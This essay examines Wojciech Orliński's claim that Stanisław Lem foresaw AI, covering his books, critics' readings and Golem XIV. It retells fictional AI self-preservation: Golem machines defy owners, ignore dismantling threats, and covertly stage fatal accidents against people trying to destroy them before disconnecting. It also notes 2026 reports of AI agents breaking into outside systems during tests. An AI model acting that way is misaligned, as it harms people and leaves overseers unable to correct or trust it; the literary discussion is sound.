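# Wojciech Orliński on whether Stanisław Lem foresaw artificial intelligence

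## Who is Wojciech Orliński, and why is Lem called a prophet of AI?

Wojciech Orliński (born 1969) is a Polish journalist, author and chemistry teacher who has written about Stanisław Lem for about twenty years. Lem (1921–2006) was Poland's best-known science fiction writer, and many Poles credit him with having predicted artificial intelligence, along with the internet, the smartphone and virtual reality. Orliński (2026) gives a mixed view in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* ("AI, or Scenarios for the End of the World"), published in the weekly *Polityka*. He says that Lem meant a good part of his fiction as a joke, but also that Lem had already imagined how a harmless-looking chatbot could hurt people.

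### Orliński and his books on Lem

Orliński earned his chemistry degree at the University of Warsaw in 1994. After working for several smaller papers, he joined *Gazeta Wyborcza*, one of Poland's largest dailies, in 1997 and stayed until 2024. He now teaches chemistry at a Warsaw secondary school and contributes to *Polityka*. According to Conrad Festival's profile *Wojciech Orliński*, he has kept his blog, *Ekskursje w dyskursie* ("Excursions into Discourse"), since August 2006. He has written more than a dozen books, some about technology rather than literature. In 2013 he published *Internet. Czas się bać* ("The Internet: Time to Be Afraid"), and he later wrote a biography of Paul Baran, the Polish-born engineer who pioneered the internet's technical development in the 1960s. He has also written science fiction.

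Three of the books are about Lem. *Co to są sepulki? Wszystko o Lemie* ("What Are Sepulki? Everything About Lem") came out in March 2007. Sepulki are objects that Lem mentioned in his comic space stories but never explained. Culture.pl's notice *Co to są sepulki?* (2007) describes the book as a lexicon and the first guide to Lem's life and work, with entries on his books, the film adaptations, his opinions, his friends and his enemies. Orliński wrote openly as a fan, and in the introduction he hoped to infect at least one reader with his fascination.

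The biography, *Lem. Życie nie z tej ziemi* ("Lem: A Life Out of This World", 2017), followed ten years later. It runs to 440 pages, and Przekrój's profile *Wojciech Orliński* calls it the first biography of Lem. Wołk (2018) reviewed it in *Stanisław Lem, Holocaust Survivor*, for the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, together with Agnieszka Gajewska's 2016 study of the war in Lem's fiction. He found that Orliński relied less on archives than on published memoirs, letters, diaries and talks with people who had known Lem, and gave most of his pages to the years after 1945. Wołk liked the book but thought it egocentric, "a sort of gonzo biography", in which Orliński recalls his own childhood and brings in his mother, a retired doctor, to comment on Lem's illnesses. The book portrays Lem as a man who loved buffoonery, in print and at home, and was also "exceptionally insightful in his prognoses"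 about science and civilization. Orliński has evidently seen Lem both ways for a long time. In the biography he already found "something like the Internet" in one of Lem's 1950s novels, and he ended with his interview with Lem from the late 1990s, in which Lem listed several dangers of computer technology and said that people use progress "mainly to do terrible things".

The most recent of the three is *Lem w PRL-u* ("Lem in the Polish People's Republic", 2021), a 504-page selection of Lem's letters. From 1955 Lem kept carbon copies of his typed letters, and his son Tomasz now holds them. Bukowski (2022) reports in *Osobliwość lemowych kalk* that only about a fifth of the text is Orliński's, and that Orliński considers it his best book for that reason. The letters deal with failed film projects, publishers, censors, cars, power cuts and a shop that would not sell Lem halva. The publisher,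 Wydawnictwo Literackie, bills Orliński as "the world's foremost expert on Lem" in its notice for *Lem w PRL-u*. This is advertising, but Orliński has read more on Lem than most people, which helps in judging whether Lem meant a given page in earnest. That expertise does not extend to how present-day AI works, which he approaches as a chemist and journalist.

### Lem's life and works

Lem was born in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv in Ukraine, into a prosperous Jewish family. Most of his relatives died in the Holocaust. He survived the German occupation on false papers, working as a mechanic and welder. After the war he moved with his parents to Kraków, where he finished his medical studies but skipped the last examinations to avoid becoming an army doctor. As a junior assistant in Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar on the study of science, he had access, rare in Poland at the time, to foreign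 writing on information theory and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He had started publishing science fiction in 1946. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* places his best period in the dozen years after 1956, when he published seventeen books, including the novel *Solaris* (1961). In the early 1970s he turned to what Polish critics call his apocrypha, pieces written as reviews of, or forewords to, books that do not exist. In his last years he wrote essays and hardly any fiction.

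Four parts of this output matter for artificial intelligence:

- *Dialogi* ("Dialogues", 1957), philosophical conversations that apply cybernetics to minds and societies.
- *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of non-fiction on where technology could lead, including machines that think.
- *Golem XIV* (in part 1973, in full 1981), a book in the form of lectures by a superintelligent computer.
- The computing essays of the 1990s, many of them written for the Polish edition of *PC Magazine* and collected in *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Secret of the Chinese Room", 1996) and *Bomba megabitowa* ("The Megabit Bomb", 1999).

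### Lem the prophet

In 1972 Lem joined the futurology commission of the Polish Academy of Sciences, which gave him some official standing as a student of the future. Sęk (2022), in *Luminarz z ery antropocenu*, recalls that the Polish parliament declared 2021, the centenary of Lem's birth, a Lem Year, and complains that there was little sign of it in practice. The organisers chose the motto "I have seen the future". The literary scholar Stanisław Bereś, who had published a book of conversations with Lem, wrote a tribute for the occasion. *Widziałem przyszłość* (Bereś, 2021) traced Lem's international standing mainly to the surprising accuracy of his long-range forecasts, and listed "artificial intelligence" among them, alongside spaceflight, virtual reality and genetic engineering. Bereś named no passage in which Lem made the AI forecast. Tributes seldom do, which is a large part of the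 difficulty with calling Lem a prophet of AI.

Polish schoolchildren also encounter Lem as a prophet in class. The government's online education platform, ZPE, offers a unit called *Proroctwa Stanisława Lema* ("The Prophecies of Stanisław Lem"), which presents this conclusion before pupils have read any of his work. It opens by stating that many of Lem's forecasts have already come true, and it says that *Dialogi* proved prophetic after thirty years. One of the lesson's aims is for pupils to "prove" the futurological character of Lem's arguments.

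The unit's main text on AI is an extract from *Bomba megabitowa*, which fits rather awkwardly with the unit's title. In it, Lem declares that all efforts to make artificial intelligence have been futile, after about half a century of trying. He wrote that a kind of slavery that processes signs had advanced instead, meaning that computers took over more and more human tasks without understanding any of them. No network, in his view, had a mind of its own. Where a machine seemed to show a crumb of reason, specialists had learned to find partial substitutes for reason by exploiting places where the form of language and its meaning grow together. A reader in 2026 may well think of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. But Lem was explaining why machines merely seemed to think. On whether they ever really could,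 he counted two camps and refused to join the argument again, calling the answer "also" a matter of faith. ZPE asks pupils to interpret that remark as a paradox, but doesn't ask them how it fits with the unit's title.

Most of the popular lists are about other inventions. The Polish Institute in Vienna marked the centenary by reprinting an article from Culture.pl, a Polish state-funded culture site, under a German title that means "Lem's prophecies that came true". Instytut Polski's *Lems Prophezeiungen, die sich bewahrheitet haben* (2021) matches passages with products:

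| Lem's text | What Lem described | What the article sees in it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Magellanic Cloud* (1955) | A library stored on tiny crystals, which people consult by radio through a pocket receiver | The internet, Google and the smartphone |
| *Dialogi* (1957) | Computer networks that grow from national to planetary | The internet |
| *Return from the Stars* (1961) | A one-page device that displays books held on crystals | The e-book reader |
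| *Summa Technologiae* (1964) | "Phantomatics", artificial worlds that nobody could tell from the real one | Virtual reality |

Some of these predictions are good. The crystal library is a fine guess for 1955, when a computer filled a room. Other items in the article are not predictions. Will Wright, who designed the computer game *The Sims*, named a Lem story as his inspiration, so Lem influenced the game rather than predicting it. Lem first became known as a prophet for anticipating the internet, and AI hardly appears in the article. The closest example is the "electronic bard", a machine that writes poetry in a comic story from *The Cyberiad* (1965). The real-world counterparts given for it were some experimental verse-writing programs online and an "electronic bard" modelled on Lem's at the Copernicus Science Centre in Warsaw.

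The press has added to Lem's reputation as a prophet. Krowoderska.pl's magazine article *Stanisław Lem przewidział, co internet zrobi z ludzkim mózgiem* ("Stanisław Lem Predicted What the Internet Will Do to the Human Brain") consists almost entirely of ideas and sentences from Lem's *PC Magazine* columns. In them, Lem warned of forged information, of states using the network to spread propaganda against each other, and of a flood of messages that no brain could absorb. According to the article, these predictions describe the internet of 2018 if you just change the future tense to the present. The article also mentions one wrong prediction, that people would not buy shoes and clothes online because they need to try them on. The columns are shrewd, but Lem wrote them between 1994 and 1998, when he could already watch the web grow, so they show that he observed a new technology well more than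 that he foresaw it decades ahead. The crystal library of 1955 is much better evidence of such foresight.

Lem may never have made the most famous remark attributed to him, that he had no idea how many idiots there were in the world until he used the internet. Memes, articles and even scholars credit him with it, and Sęk printed it with Lem's name as the motto of his journal article. Nobody has found where Lem said or wrote it. Krowoderska.pl reports a long, fruitless search and suspects that no source exists, and even Instytut Polski, in its list of Lem's triumphs, grants that the attribution is doubtful. The wording also varies. Lem "looked into" the internet in one version and "used" it in another. A reader's comment under the Krowoderska.pl article repeats a claim that Lem said it by telephone on a Polish television programme in 2005, but provides no recording or transcript. A Polish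 fact-check from May 2024, listed in the database CIMPLE Explorer (2024), rated the quotation "not verifiable", which seems right.

Lem did at least express the sentiment. In an interview from about 2003, Maciejewski, in *Rzeczywistość jest ciekawsza* ("Reality Is More Interesting"), suggested to Lem that he had foreseen both virtual reality and the internet and now seemed disappointed in them. Lem agreed that one had to keep one's distance. He said his e-mail came mostly from children or eccentrics, and that his secretary was his "anti-internet filter". Somebody could easily have shortened that to a line about idiots, though there is no evidence that anybody did.

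Scholars disagree about how far Lem should be read as a prophet. *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future* (2022) claims that he foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts. In the same journal issue, Swirski (2022), in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet*, asked whether anyone should read Lem as a futurologist, and argued that Lem was always less interested in predicting the future than in exploring the conceptual limits of science and its technological offshoots. A journalist raised a similar doubt in Spider's Web a week before Orliński's *Polityka* article. *Zamiast baz na Marsie dostaliśmy cyfrowy nadzór* (2026) ("Instead of Bases on Mars We Got Digital Surveillance") responds to the common claim that Lem predicted the internet by arguing that good science fiction rarely announces what will happen, and more often follows one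 tendency to its end and asks what becomes of people.

This doubt has some force, but it does not settle the question. A writer who explores what is possible can still be right about what happens, and Lem did sometimes commit himself to predictions. The main problem with the dispute is that people have not agreed on what "foresaw" means.

### Three things that "foresaw AI" can mean

Some people who call Lem a prophet of AI may mean that he expected thinking machines to exist. This is the easiest claim to establish and the least impressive, because many others expected them too by the time *Dialogi* appeared in 1957. The British mathematician Alan Turing had discussed whether machines could think in 1950, and American researchers had given artificial intelligence its name by 1956. Thanks to Choynowski's seminar, Lem was reading the literature these ideas came from.

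A much stronger claim is that Lem foresaw how people would build such machines. That includes whether engineers would write out the rules of thought by hand or set up a process that finds them, whether the builders would understand the result, and what sort of organisations would pay for the work. Lem could easily have been wrong on these questions, as many specialists were, and readers can compare what he wrote with the machines that now exist.

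The remaining claim is about what thinking machines would do to people's work, their judgement and, in the worst case, their lives. A story can get every component of the machine wrong and still be right about these effects, so the objection that Lem was only joking or speculating weakens this claim less than the other two. Orliński's September 2026 argument about how AI could kill is mainly a claim of this kind. Such claims are also the hardest to assess, because much of what Lem described has not happened.

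## Which of Lem's stories does Orliński take as serious forecasts?

In his September 2026 article, Orliński says that a minority of Lem's fiction tries in earnest to predict the future, and he gives *Golem XIV* as an example. He says Lem conceived a considerable part of his prose as a joke, such as "Tragedia pralnicza" ("The Washing Machine Tragedy"), a short story about ever cleverer washing machines.

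The remark covers only Lem's fiction, not *Summa Technologiae* or the computing essays, where he discussed thinking machines directly. It also leaves much of the fiction unclassified. *Solaris*, for example, a novel about a planet with a thinking ocean, is neither a joke nor a forecast.

### The washing machines

"Tragedia pralnicza" first appeared in 1963, in the collection *Noc księżycowa* ("Moonlit Night"), according to Telltale Books' *V (The Washing Machine Tragedy)*. The narrator is Ijon Tichy, a space traveller who appears in many of Lem's comic stories. He comes home from his eleventh voyage and finds the newspapers full of the rivalry between two manufacturers, Nuddlegg (Newton in the English translation) and Snodgrass. Nuddlegg's washing machines sort whites from coloureds and wash, wring, iron, patch and hem the laundry. They also embroider the owner's monogram and stitch improving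 mottoes on the towels. According to one motto in *Mosógéptragédia*, the Hungarian translation, a robot will wait on anyone who is up at dawn.

Snodgrass answers with a machine that composes its own verses for the embroidery. Nuddlegg's next machine writes sonnets, and Snodgrass's keeps the family talking during breaks in the television programme. Nuddlegg then uses full-page advertisements, with a picture of a sneering, bug-eyed washer, to ask whether people want a washing machine smarter than they are. Snodgrass ignores this and brings out a model that does the laundry, knits, holds conversations, does the children's homework, makes economic projections for the head of the family and gives Freudian interpretations of dreams. Later the machines slip out of their owners' control, and lawyers have to argue about the legal status of thinking machines.

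Orliński says that Lem's washing machine story was "of course" not a serious forecast. Lem got the idea from the first automatic washing machines, which had come onto Western markets a good decade before they reached Polish homes. Orliński seems right, because the comedy depends on the appliance being a washing machine and on each improvement having less to do with washing.

Still, a reader in 2026 will recognise that last model. People ask chatbots for homework, verses, conversation, financial advice and something close to therapy, and the companies that make them compete by releasing cleverer ones. The passage describes what people would want from a talking machine better than most entries on the popular lists of Lem's prophecies do. But if Orliński is right about the joke, Lem was trying to think of the silliest things a washing machine could do, so the passage can match the present closely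 without being a prediction.

### Jokes with a serious point

Lem gave a reason to be careful about calling his stories jokes. When Orliński interviewed him in Kraków in the summer of 1996, probably for the conversation that closes the biography, he remarked that critics rarely analysed the humour in Lem's books. Lem replied that some topics, such as genetics, were "unsuitable for serious treatment". He had drawn weird skeletons for *The Star Diaries*, the collection of Tichy's travels, to make the subject less horrible. He said there were no punks or Mohawks then, but he had a feeling that people would do wild things of that kind once they controlled human genetics. To present such situations, he "had to create a pattern of levity".

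The skeletons are a joke, but Lem was serious about the expectation behind them. A reader who took *The Star Diaries* only as comedy would miss that.

Lem's other reasons for being funny had nothing to do with the future. He used nonsense to get political satire past the communist censors. In one tale a monster eats the members of an orchestra one by one while everybody pretends not to notice, and Lem paired it with a harmless tale to make it easier to publish. He also took small revenges on real people by giving them silly names, such as Malapucyus Pandemonius for Karl Marx. When he summed up his kinds of humour, he listed only camouflage and revenge, leaving out genetics. He did not say that his reason for joking about genetics also applied to thinking machines, so the interview supports reading some of the comedy seriously but does not prove that the robot stories should be read that way.

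Lem also made a serious prediction about artificial intelligence that day, and it was wrong. Orliński had noticed that there was no computer in the room. Lem blamed the power cuts in his neighbourhood, and added that nobody had yet invented a machine to write a book instead of a writer and that probably nobody ever would. Chatbots now write whole books on request. Lem had joked about machine writing decades earlier, with washing machines that composed sonnets in 1963 and a machine that outdid every human poet in *The Cyberiad* two years later. Those jokes were more accurate than his serious prediction, so readers who look for his foresight only in his serious writing will miss some of it.

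The Polish philosophers Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, read five comic stories from *The Cyberiad* as serious warnings about AI. The heroes are Trurl and Klapaucius, robots who build machines for a living. In "How the World Was Saved", Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with the letter n. When it is asked to make Nothing, it begins to remove things from the universe. The constructors stop it before it finishes, but it cannot repair the damage because it can bring back only things that begin with n, and it offers nonsense, narrow-mindedness and nausea.

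Krzanowski and Polak conclude from this that a machine that looks harmless may have the power to destroy, that people may find it almost impossible to stop once it is running, and that they may be unable to undo what it did. They add that engineers cannot foresee the behaviour of a general-purpose machine, because it can interact with the world in too many ways. The story supports this fairly well. Trurl's machine carries out a request as worded, without malice or malfunction, and the trouble comes from the gap between the words and what anybody wanted. AI safety researchers worry about the same gap. In *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, the two philosophers describe the funny stories as "precisely sketched, hardcore philosophical arguments" and treat nearly all of *The Cyberiad* as a set of thought experiments.

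Some of Krzanowski and Polak's other readings are strained. In "Trurl's Machine" a gigantic thinking machine insists that two and two make seven, takes offence when Trurl insults it, tears itself from its foundations and chases him. They take this as a warning that superintelligent systems could follow a logic that people cannot understand. A machine that can't add two and two seems more likely to be stupid, and the joke is that it is also touchy. They also conclude from "Trurl's Electronic Bard" that machine-made art is bound to be empty. Yet by their own summary the bard produces masterpieces, and becomes a nuisance because it produces so many that nobody wants any more.

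Even the story about Nothing is not a forecast. Lem shows what could follow if somebody built a certain kind of machine, but he doesn't claim that anybody will. Krzanowski and Polak can therefore be right that the jokes are serious even if Orliński is right that few of the stories are predictions. His remark leaves out the comic stories that contain a sound argument, which may be some of the most useful stories Lem wrote about AI.

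### Two scholars on Lem as a futurologist

Swirski, a Canadian literary scholar who talked with Lem at length in 1992, is much harder on Lem as a prophet than Orliński is. He mainly complains that admirers pick out the correct predictions and forget the rest. His first example is Hugo Gernsback, the American magazine editor, who predicted in 1927 that within twenty years planes would fly from New York to Paris in twelve hours. But in the same editorial, Gernsback also predicted that medicine would have eliminated cancer by then. Swirski compares this way of making predictions to spraying a distant target with an assault rifle until a bullet happens to hit.

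He finds the same pattern in Lem. The crystal memory of *The Magellanic Cloud* features prominently on every list of Lem's prophecies, but in the novel people invent it in the twenty-seventh century, whereas compact discs went on sale less than thirty years after the book came out. Lem admitted that how fast computers developed had completely surprised him. Swirski says that anyone who wants to be a futurologist should publish a series of concrete, dated predictions and then wait.

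That is a fair test, though Swirski doesn't always keep to it. He also faults Lem for writing about cloning without mentioning the Argentine company that now clones polo horses, a standard no forecaster could meet.

Another of Swirski's examples shows why Orliński's distinction is useful. In *The Futurological Congress* (1971), a Japanese delegate presents plans for an 800-storey skyscraper that will rise from the seabed to the stratosphere. Swirski divides a height of ten kilometres by 800, gets storeys 12.5 metres high, and calls this an "egregious error". But the book is a grotesque comedy whose hero keeps waking from drugged dreams in a sewer full of rats, and the skyscraper is more plausibly a joke about futurologists than Lem's arithmetic mistake. Setting the jokes aside, as Orliński does, means no longer counting the skyscraper among Lem's failures or the homework-writing washing machine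 among his successes.

Lem did not hold himself to any such rule. Swirski quotes a letter from October 1974 in which Lem noticed an "uncanny similarity" between a serious theory of the universe, published in *Nature* in 1973, and a "deliberately loony and absurd" one he had put in a Tichy story three years earlier. Lem said he had been joking, but he was still pleased with the match. According to Swirski, Lem had a habit of pointing out a hit, dismissing the idea of seeking fame for it because he was only a writer of fiction, and then pointing out another. His later remarks about what he had foreseen are therefore a poor guide to what he meant when he wrote.

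Jerzy Jarzębski, a Kraków scholar who wrote the commentary to Lem's collected works, is gentler. Interviewed in Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), he said that Lem's greatness lay in a universal message and in a gift for drawing conclusions from inventions in one field and applying them to others, rather than in always being a step ahead of scientific discoveries. One of his examples is "Friend", in which a computer decides to seize control of human civilisation. Lem was wrong about how engineers would build the machine, which takes up a vast space lit by old-fashioned lamps and would now be the size of a laptop. Jarzębski thinks the story is really about the man who helps the computer, a loner and a failure who betrays humanity because it makes him feel powerful. Lem may well have been right about what such a machine could do to a person.

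Jarzębski's reading of the comic robots also weakens the case for treating them as studies of AI. He says that the robots in *Fables for Robots*, a companion to *The Cyberiad*, start wars and crave worthless things, which makes them very much like humans, "especially politicians". If that is right, many of Lem's robots represent people. Jarzebski (1986) had read the Tichy stories in a similar way three decades earlier, in *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries*. He took their common theme to be the presumptuousness of the intellect, and described the early ones as farce that parodies people who pass off their own opinions as general truths.

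Lem also put thinking machines into books that were not comic. In *Fiasco*, a late novel published in Poland in 1987, an expedition to contact aliens carries a computer named GOD. Jarzębski explains that the computer cannot be objective because humans built every element of its reasoning, and that when the aliens ask to be left alone, it decides to force a confrontation, with disastrous results. The novel may not be a serious forecast, though, because Lem could have meant it as a warning about people who cannot accept a refusal.

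### What Orliński said before 2026

Orliński's earlier statements are more favorable to Lem's predictions, though they are mostly about inventions other than AI. In the 1996 interview he asked whether Lem simply disliked technological progress, and did not present him as a prophet. But in the 2017 biography he credited a 1950s novel with predicting something like the internet.

Orliński's most enthusiastic remarks date from 2021, Lem's centenary year. That year a spokesman for Lem's Polish publisher told the journalist Roisin Kiberd that it was "popular to read Lem as a prophet", in a profile that Madan reposted as *Stanislaw Lem*. Orliński said on 7 September in Oleksiak's *VISIONARY* (2021), a Culture.pl podcast episode, that Lem was definitely the first Polish science fiction writer to describe devices that strongly resemble iPhones, iPads and Kindles. He added that Lem's books of 1954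 and 1961 contained the entire concept of e-books and something quite like the internet. He attributed this to Lem's hard reading in Western scientific publications and his engineer's imagination. He said that gadgets in bad science fiction work at the press of a button, and that it takes an engineer's mind to imagine how a gadget that does not exist yet could fail.

Orliński made his strongest claim for Lem on the dangers of the internet. He said Lem was warning about them in 1995, when nobody else in Poland was and "almost nobody worldwide", "so he was the first cyber pessimist". But "almost nobody" allows for others, so Lem may not have been the first.

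In that episode, the argument that Lem foresaw artificial intelligence came from another guest, Culture.pl's literature specialist Mikołaj Gliński. He compared Lem's imaginary history of literature written by computers with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, though he granted that Lem's piece was humorous and ironic. Orliński pointed out in 2021 that Lem never used the term "technological singularity", which means a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Admirers, including Kiberd, credit Lem with anticipating the idea.

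Orliński's 2026 remark about jokes is consistent with his earlier comments, because the novels he praised in 2021 were not comic and the internet warnings came from essays. By 2026 he had moved from pocket devices and networks to thinking machines, which Lem joked about far more often, so he needed to say which book he was taking seriously.

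## What does Orliński say "Golem XIV" got right?

Orliński singles out *Golem XIV* as a serious attempt to predict the future. He credits Lem with choosing roughly the right years, seeing why an army would want a machine in command, and describing the internet and the way chip companies now work. He also says Lem showed how AI could come to kill people.

The Polish page gives only the opening of Orliński's article. The fullest available copy is a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Он убьет нас всех* (2026) ("It Will Kill Us All"), which breaks off mid-sentence just as the machines in Lem's story begin to misbehave. The translator also mistranslated Orliński's term for Lem's late pieces, "quasi-stories", as "quasi-sermons", and changed his claim that Lem meant a considerable part of his fiction as a joke to "the greater part". Readers have to piece together how Orliński thinks AI could kill from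 this text and Lem's book.

### A book of lectures by a machine

Lem presented *Golem XIV* as an American academic book. The title page of the current Polish edition, *Golem XIV* (2019), lists Indiana University Press as the publisher and 2047 as the year. Irving T. Creve, a fictional researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), signs the foreword in 2027. Two lectures by the computer follow, then an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp. Bereś (2015) writes in *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts") that the lectures fill 94 of about 140 pages, while the two men tell the story in only a dozen or so.

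The foreword and the first lecture came out in 1973, in a volume of forewords to imaginary books. The afterword was published with the full text in 1981. The dates matter for judging Lem's foresight because everything about networks and computer-building comes from the foreword, and the machines harm people only in the afterword.

In Creve's history, the US government founds an agency in 1986 to build a machine that can direct the country's whole defence. To make it loyal, the engineers build obedience to the President and the national interest into its structure, much as evolution gave people drives they cannot will away. They do not teach it ethics the way people learn ethics. A professor named Eldon Patch warns that a sufficiently advanced computer could still question any value its makers gave it, and might find a way round a command it could not openly defy. Officials dismiss his paper,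 and somebody starts a campaign to discredit him.

Patch turns out to be right. In 2023 Golem XII, as chief of the general staff during a crisis in Patagonia, assesses a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. It then insults three members of a Senate commission, and its owners take it apart. Golem XIII has an incurable "schizophrenic defect" before anyone starts it up. Golem XIV tells a panel of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's war doctrine or America's position in the world, and does not change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. A rival machine, Honest Annie, studies for nine months and then stops answering anyone. These computers run on light instead of electricity, so Creve remarks that the United States has spent 276 billion dollars on a team of "luminous philosophers". The Pentagon lends the two survivors to MIT, where Golem XIV starts lecturing.

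Golem has a low opinion of its audience. It explains that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, that human reason is a makeshift, and that people will have to give up their natural form if they want to keep up. In ИноСМИ's translation, Orliński calls the lecturer "that same washing machine", after Lem's comic story, and says that the book has aged, but beautifully.

### The dates

Orliński places the lectures around 2026, though he admits that Lem gives no exact date. The philosopher Wojewoda (2025), in *Projekt Golem XXV*, mistakes the book's fictional date, 2047, for the year Lem expected the intelligent machine to appear. By 2047 both computers have long been silent, and Popp is looking back on them.

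| Year in the book | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The US government founds the agency that will build the machines |
| Just after 2000 | Engineers start developing new generations of computers in simulation |
| 2019 | An institute in Illinois produces a computer that passes every test of loyalty |
| 2020 | Golem I takes a post in the White House brain trust; Golem VI commands a NATO exercise and beats a team of West Point's best graduates |
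| 2023 | Golem XII refuses to work with a general |
| 2027 | Creve signs the foreword |
| 2047 | The book appears with Popp's afterword |

Orliński's estimate is about as good as anyone can make, but Lem's chronology is not quite consistent. Golem XIV replaces Golem XII after the incidents of 2023 and takes nearly two years to start. The official inquiry lasts another two years. That leaves hardly any time for lectures before the foreword of 2027, yet Creve mentions people who have been dealing with Golem for years.

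Lem does not seem to have worked out the dates carefully, and he may have picked the 2020s mainly because they were half a century away. It is a pleasing coincidence that people now argue about superintelligence in the same years that Golem lectures at MIT. But the specific dates are wrong, since no computer commanded a NATO exercise in 2020.

### A commander that doesn't want to command

Orliński explains the military project by the need for speed. In ИноСМИ's text, he says that seconds decide battles today, so an army wastes time if a computer has to advise a human commander who then decides and gives the order. To go faster, he argues, the army has to remove the commander as an unnecessary intermediary.

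Lem has Creve give much the same reason. Up to the twelfth generation, military computers are better than people only in speed, but that makes humans the part of the defence system that delays the proper response. But Lem was thinking of nuclear war, and his computers connect radar stations with missiles. General Stewart Eagleton, who first proposes a "Single Strategist", wants one machine to weigh military, economic, political and social data and keep improving America's global position through every stage before a war. Orliński has updated Lem's scenario by moving it to the battlefield.

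The argument from speed works in either setting, but Lem did not have to predict it. Bereś notes that work on such machines had been going on since the end of the Second World War, because people already understood that a machine would be quicker than a general. Lem added the possibility that a machine clever enough to command an army might not want to. In the second lecture, included in the full English text in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, Golem says it turned the job down because the strategy was futile, not because it hated evil.

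Lem was also wrong about who would pay for AI. In his book, Congress and the Pentagon fund Golem, and nobody sells it to the public. Wojewoda points out that large corporations now decide how AI develops and make it as a product for customers. Orliński's own example of who profits from the boom is Nvidia.

### The network and the chip factories

Orliński says that Lem predicted the internet in 1973, before the word existed. He adds that this is not so surprising, because prototypes of such networks were already working. ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, had indeed been running since 1969.

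In Lem's foreword, engineers use the Federal Information Network at night, when there is little other traffic, as one enormous computer in which to develop new machines. They have had the idea for some time, but no single computer had the capacity for it. Nobody in the passage uses the network to read or to write to anyone, so it is not much like the internet most people know. The passage is weak evidence that Lem predicted the internet, a claim Spider's Web considers too easy, but better evidence that he understood how much computing power machine intelligence might need, for which Orliński gives him no credit.

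Orliński is more interested in fabless manufacturing, in which a company designs chips and pays another company to make them. *Kryzys Intela zla wrozba dla krajow NATO* ("Intel's Crisis, a Bad Omen for NATO Countries"), a 2025 bulletin from the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), names Nvidia as an example. Another is AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors for personal computers, which disposed of its factories in 2008. Both usually have their chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Orliński calls TSMC a monopolist, which is an exaggeration if PTI is right that it has 64 per cent of the contract chipmaking market.

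Orliński sees this business model in the part of the foreword where engineers stop building physical prototypes and simulate the machine's behaviour on the network instead. He says that in 1973 everybody except Lem assumed a manufacturer needed a factory, and that Lem therefore understood the business better than the people in it.

The passage does not support this. Creve explains that engineers had physically built each generation of computers until about 2000. They then get through the next sixty-five generations in barely a decade on the network, where each exists only as symbols. They build a physical machine only when a design seems good enough, which happens at the seventy-eighth and seventy-ninth generations. Simulation has replaced the prototype, but somebody still has to build the finished computer, and Lem shows no interest in who owns the plant. A fabless company has its chips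 made in somebody else's factory. This is separate from simulation, since a company with factories can also simulate its chips first and a fabless company could in principle do without simulation.

Lem's explanation, which Bereś quotes from their published conversations, is also about design. Lem asked why anyone should build generation after generation of real computers when they could build them mathematically, inside a large mother computer. The agency in the book orders its machines from IBM and other large private firms, but governments commonly buy weapons that way, and the arrangement would have surprised nobody in 1973.

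Orliński may not mean the claim entirely seriously, since he goes on to say that Steve Jobs, because he hadn't read Lem, insisted on doing everything his own way until the end of the last century and lost a great deal of money. Lem does deserve credit for the more modest prediction that engineers would simulate computers on other computers before building them. Chip designers now do this whether or not their companies own a factory.

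### How the machines could kill

Orliński writes that people looking at a chatbot's window can hardly believe it could harm them. He says that researchers avoid the questions of how and why it would, which makes their warnings harder to believe, and that Lem has fortunately imagined the answers for everybody.

Some researchers do answer them. In *Agent 002*, the economist Growiec (2025) wrote a story about how AI could soon destroy humanity. He begins by complaining that people cannot imagine a nonhuman intelligent being, and that the aliens in late twentieth-century science fiction therefore reflect the culture and fears of their time. Lem was alert to the same mistake. His character Creve insists that Golem is not an enlarged human brain and that almost all human motives are foreign to it.

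The readable text of Orliński's article ends before he gives Lem's answer, just as he reaches the malfunctions of about 2023 and the conflicts between machines and people, which in the book means Golem XII and its insults. The picture caption and headline on *Polityka*'s page hint at where he was going, though an editor may have written both. According to the caption, a network now controls air traffic, the safety of nuclear power plants, trains, factories and the chemical composition of tap water. According to the headline, a problem thrown out of the door will come back through the window, which sounds like Patch's argument about machines that cannot disobey openly.

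Popp's afterword, which Bereś retells, is the most likely source for the rest. A terrorist group called the Humanity Salvation Squad, or "Hussites" for short, sets out to destroy Golem and Honest Annie, obtains plutonium and is prepared to use nuclear blackmail. Then the brakes lock on lorries full of explosives, fires and explosions follow, and some of the attackers come down with meningitis. Each event looks natural, and nobody ever proves that a machine arranged them or finds out which of the two it was. Soon afterwards both machines briefly draw a huge amount of power, disconnect themselves and never speak again.

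If this is the scenario Orliński had in mind, Lem answers both of his questions. The machine hurts people because they are trying to destroy it, and it does so through accidents too ordinary for anyone to trace. The caption would bring the method up to date, since a machine that could reach railways and waterworks through a network could cause plenty of accidents. AI models did break into real outside systems during tests in 2026, and *Sztuczna apokalipsa* ("Artificial Apocalypse"; Bendyk, 2026), published in *Polityka* on the same day, described almost daily reports of AI agents doing such things. But the models in those tests were pursuing tasks that people had set them, whereas Lem's machine protects itself and hides what it has done.

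The afterword also changes how we should read the foreword. Creve writes in 2027 that Golem does not care about power, so machines like it pose no threat of taking over humanity. Wojewoda accepts this and concludes that people should worry more about other people misusing AI. But Creve is writing while Golem is still talking to him, and Popp, who writes the afterword, knows what came later. A machine that doesn't want to rule anyone can still be dangerous to those who get in its way. Even Bereś seems to overlook this when he says early in his essay that the computers' revolt harms nobody and only costs the government money, though a few pages later he tells the story of the lorries and the meningitis.

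Still, this episode falls far short of the claim in the article's summary that Lem described how AI could kill us all. The machines in the afterword defeat one armed group and then leave. In the second lecture, Golem discusses killing on a much larger scale, but by people. It describes genetic weapons that people could spread in air or water, so that a thimbleful would bring down a powerful state after three or four generations without anyone suspecting an attack.

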